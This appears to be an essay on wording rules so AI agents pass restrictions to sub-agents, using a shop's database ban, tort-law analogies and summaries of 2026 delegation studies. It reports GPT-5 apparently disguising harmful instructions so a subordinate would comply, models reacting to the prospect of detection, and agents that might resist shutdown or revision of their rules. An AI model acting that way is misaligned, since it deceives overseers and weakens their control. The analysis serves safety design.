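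Even with this narrower wording, the rule should address shutdown separately. If the shop tries to switch the agent off while its sub-agents are still working, the agent could treat its duty to supervise them as a reason to stay on. The rule should require the agent to accept shutdown in every case, and to start only sub-agents that stop when it does or that a person can stop.

A critic could object that an agent with only a limit would be allowed to do nothing while another team's software wrecked the database. Constraints have always faced this kind of objection, and Nozick left open whether they must give way to prevent a catastrophe. For the shop, a duty to report would deal with most of the problem. An agent that noticed an unauthorised change would tell a named person and leave the response to them, so the shop would be warned without giving the agent a reason to take control.

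### Whose acts count

The words "performing your task" limit the first agent's responsibility, much as tort law does not hold a householder liable for an accident with the roofer's van. If the sub-agent is a coding service that many teams use, and it later alters the database at another team's request, the first agent has not broken its rule.

Suppose instead that the sub-agent keeps the password the agent gave it and uses it the next day on an unrelated job. On a narrow reading, it is no longer performing the agent's task. But Santayana's test for collateral negligence is based on the harm likely to follow if nobody performs the duty. It would include this misuse, which is an obvious danger of handing over a password. A drafter can settle the point by extending the rule to anybody "using access you gave them for it".

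An agent might also describe a sub-agent as an outside service that it only arranged for the shop. The Kent dentist who said he only arranged treatment lost that argument because of how his practice actually worked. A developer could look at similar facts, such as who set the sub-agent's goal, who gave it access and who used its results. If the shop chose and hired the other service itself after a recommendation, the service is working for the shop, not the agent.

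Successor systems are harder to cover with a restriction on a task. An agent that takes over the slow order page is plainly performing the same task, but a new general-purpose model that an AI system helps to train will do thousands of unrelated jobs, which a restriction on the first system's task would not cover. The developer needs a separate rule about what the system produces, for example that it must not build or train a successor without the restrictions its developer has approved. The developer should choose those restrictions, because a system with a duty to pass on its own restrictions unchanged would have a reason to oppose a developer who wanted to revise them.

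### A duty with no damages behind it

The analogy with tort is weakest after something has gone wrong. A hirer who breaches a duty can compensate the victim, but if a sub-agent's change costs the shop £200,000 in lost orders, the agent that delegated the work cannot repay any of it. The shop may have a claim against a company, but that depends on the ordinary law on companies' liability. The agent's duty is therefore useful only if it prevents harm or helps a developer detect and correct bad behaviour.

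Damages also work like a price, which a hirer can weigh against the cost of precautions. The shop has already decided against altering the database, so it does not want its agent to make a similar comparison and alter it whenever a faster page seems worth the danger.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes something closer to damages for AI agents. An agent that accepts a job would first deposit money, and could lose it if a panel decided that the agent had failed. A bad result would also damage the agent's reputation and reduce its chance of future work. The agent's owner would have to supply the money, so the deposit would give the owner a reason to use reliable agents, much as liability does. It is far less clear that the deposit would affect what the agent itself does.

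### When a sub-agent cannot be checked

Because nobody can rely on payment afterwards, a duty to ensure must affect what an agent does before it delegates. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and that it keep dividing the task until someone can. This suits code with good tests, but it helps less when a sub-agent can produce a fast page and pass every test while altering the database.

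Long chains make checking harder. If agent A engages B, and B engages C, A may be unable to see C's work. Under the DeepMind proposal, B checks C and sends A a signed report, while A checks that B is a competent checker. Suppose C breaks the restriction in 20 of 1,000 jobs and B notices 90 percent of the breaches. B will sign clean reports for two jobs in which C altered the database, and A cannot tell them from the accurate ones. B notices the other 18 breaches only after they have happened.

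Withholding the means to perform an act is safer when the act is hard to undo. The same researchers recommend that an agent give a sub-agent only the permissions it needs for its part of the work. A sub-agent with read-only access can find the missing index but cannot add it, even if it misunderstands its instructions, so the agent doesn't need to predict how the sub-agent will behave.

Some restrictions depend on information that a sub-agent lacks. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, gives the example of a sub-agent that has received only a description of a tool, when the rule depends on a client's risk profile. Under the framework, a part of the system that has the information must apply the rule, or the system must refer the decision upward. A sub-agent that cannot complete the required check in the time allowed must refuse to act. The framework also limits a sub-agent's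 authority to what every agent above it in the chain was allowed to do, so delegation cannot create new permissions.

If no adequate check is possible, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a "liability firebreak", where the agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask a person for fresh authority. Accepting liability makes sense if a company has agreed to pay. But if only the agent is liable, it loses nothing by accepting and can finish the job. A restriction meant to prevent harm should therefore require the agent to halt and ask.

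The DeepMind researchers warn that people who are asked for approval too often start giving it without much thought. This is another reason to rely on read-only access where possible and ask only when that won't work.

A fuller version of the shop's rule might read:

> Do not alter the production database. Before giving anyone part of this task, pass on this restriction in full and make sure they have no means of altering the database. If you cannot, keep that part yourself or stop and ask. If you learn that anyone has made an unauthorised change, report it, but do not try to stop others from working. Accept shutdown at any time.

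This wording is longer than "ensure that nobody performing your task alters it", but an agent can follow each sentence without working out what "ensure" requires.

### Whether restrictions survive a handoff

Xu and colleagues tested whether AI agents pass on users' restrictions when nobody is attacking the agents. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some preparation but reserves certain actions. For example, an agent might have to draft a medical referral letter but not fax it, even though a fax tool is available. They gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of equal agents and to hierarchies in which supervisors pass work down.

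| Arrangement | Tasks with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% |
| Network of equals | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy, average | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy with one level of supervisors | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy with three levels | 19.8% |

The hierarchies also completed more tasks, 97.1 percent against about 86 percent for the other arrangements. A business that looked only at completed tasks would therefore choose the arrangement most likely to break its rules. More than seven in ten of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the job. Extra levels mainly added agents with the tools to do what a missing restriction would have prohibited.

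The choice of sub-agent also mattered a great deal. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, filled every role in a hierarchy, it often dropped or weakened the restriction, but its sub-agents took forbidden actions in only 1.0 percent of tasks. When the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work under a Sol supervisor, the figure was 24.9 percent. Testing Sol by itself would have revealed almost nothing about this. This is a good reason to judge the lead agent by what its sub-agents do, as a duty to ensure would.

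Xu and colleagues then compared two safeguards. The first checked every proposed action against the user's original request, which a separate component stored outside the chain of agents. It reduced forbidden actions for every set of models and lowered completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed a list of permissions down the chain, and each agent could narrow the list but never widen it. This eliminated forbidden actions, but the agents narrowed the permissions far too much. In the worst case, the safeguard blocked more than half of the necessary actions they attempted.

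That result complicates the advice to narrow permissions at every step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that several early proposals recommend such narrowing, along with keeping evidence of who authorised what, but describes this as a shared intuition, not a settled consensus. The shop would probably do better to set read-only access centrally than to let each agent guess what the next one needs. The experiment used simulated office tools and no coding tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply to databases.

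A restriction can also fail after it reaches the sub-agent. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In their example, permission to inspect files gradually becomes permission to edit a live system's configuration. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent notes that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff note describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document.

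Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 weakened handoff notes to two setups of the agent that had to act on it. These agents chose a forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time. That rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four pieces of information to the notes: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. Omitting only the stop instruction raised the rate to 7.0 percent, while omitting any one of the other three left it at zero. So a lead agent should pass on "do not alter the database" as an order, not only as background about the shop's preferences.

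Telling the acting agent to check its authority worked nearly as well, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6 percent. But the notes remained just as misleading, so another agent that read them without this instruction could still take forbidden actions.

A more technical safeguard is to have the first agent list the user's requirements and have ordinary software sign the list so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Signed but Not Safe* that, with one small model, this cut unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4 to 9.0 percent. The remaining unsafe decisions disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct list themselves, so the weak point was the first agent's reading of the request. If hostile text misled that agent before it made the list, the signature protected the wrong requirements, and unsafe decisions rose to between 37.5 and 97.2 percent,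 depending on the model.

Chen et al. and Xu et al. both found that the danger is greatest at the start of the chain. The shop can avoid much of it by writing the ban into the database's access settings, so that no agent has to interpret it.

### Telling an agent that it will answer for others

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a non-delegable duty. Six AI models received 49 harmful requests, first alone and then in pairs in which one model could delegate to the other. Delegation often increased harmful compliance. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 15 requests on its own, but in a pair the second model fully carried out its instructions in 38 cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number fell from ten alone to two in a pair, so a second agent can also act as an extra check.

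The researchers then warned the delegating model that it would be responsible for whatever its subordinate did. After the warning, DeepSeek passed on harmful instructions in three of the 49 cases, down from 32. The number of cases in which its subordinate fully carried out the instructions fell from 38 to 11. With GPT-5, however, that number rose from 18 to 26. Ying and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 responded to the warning by making its instructions look more innocent, so that the subordinate was less likely to refuse.

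Some of the increase may instead be harmless work that a more careful GPT-5 had separated from the original request. The researchers counted a case as fully carried out if the subordinate did everything in the instructions it received. They also judged that GPT-5 had usually removed the harmful part before delegating, and that it passed on harmful instructions in only one case, both before and after the warning. The published totals don't show how much of the increase this explains.

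The warning also told the model that somebody would log and trace the subordinate's actions. DeepSeek may have responded more to the prospect of detection than to the idea of responsibility. If so, a duty to ensure might do little where the model expects nobody to look. A more informative test would give the same agents each of the five wordings in turn, on ordinary tasks like those in *MasDrift*, and count both forbidden actions and attempts to interfere with outsiders.

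### What developers have published

Tomašev and colleagues come closest to the wording about "nobody performing your task". They write that agents are accountable for the whole of any task they accept and "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors". If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's mistake harms A, then A can hold B responsible and B can turn to C. Lord Blackburn described much the same chain of claims for the owner, the neighbour and the builder in *Hughes*. The firebreak is broader, since the agent accepts liability for "all downstream actions", with no exception for acts outside the task. The paper is a research proposal, though, not a set of rules for Google's models.

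OpenAI has addressed the difference between limits and goals more directly. Its *Model Spec* (2025) consists mainly of instructions to its models and a chain of command for deciding which instruction prevails. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI presumably would not want a model to treat an unchanged database as a goal either.

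A chain of command also has to work for sub-agents. If the lead agent instructs a sub-agent to add the index, the shop's ban should override that instruction. But a sub-agent that receives only the lead agent's message has no information about the ban, which is why checking against the user's original request worked so well in *MasDrift*.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models aims to keep people in meaningful control, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The company intends it to guide models from 2027. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement would help an agent that cannot find a safe way to delegate. The shop's order page would stay slow until someone with authority over the database decided what to do.
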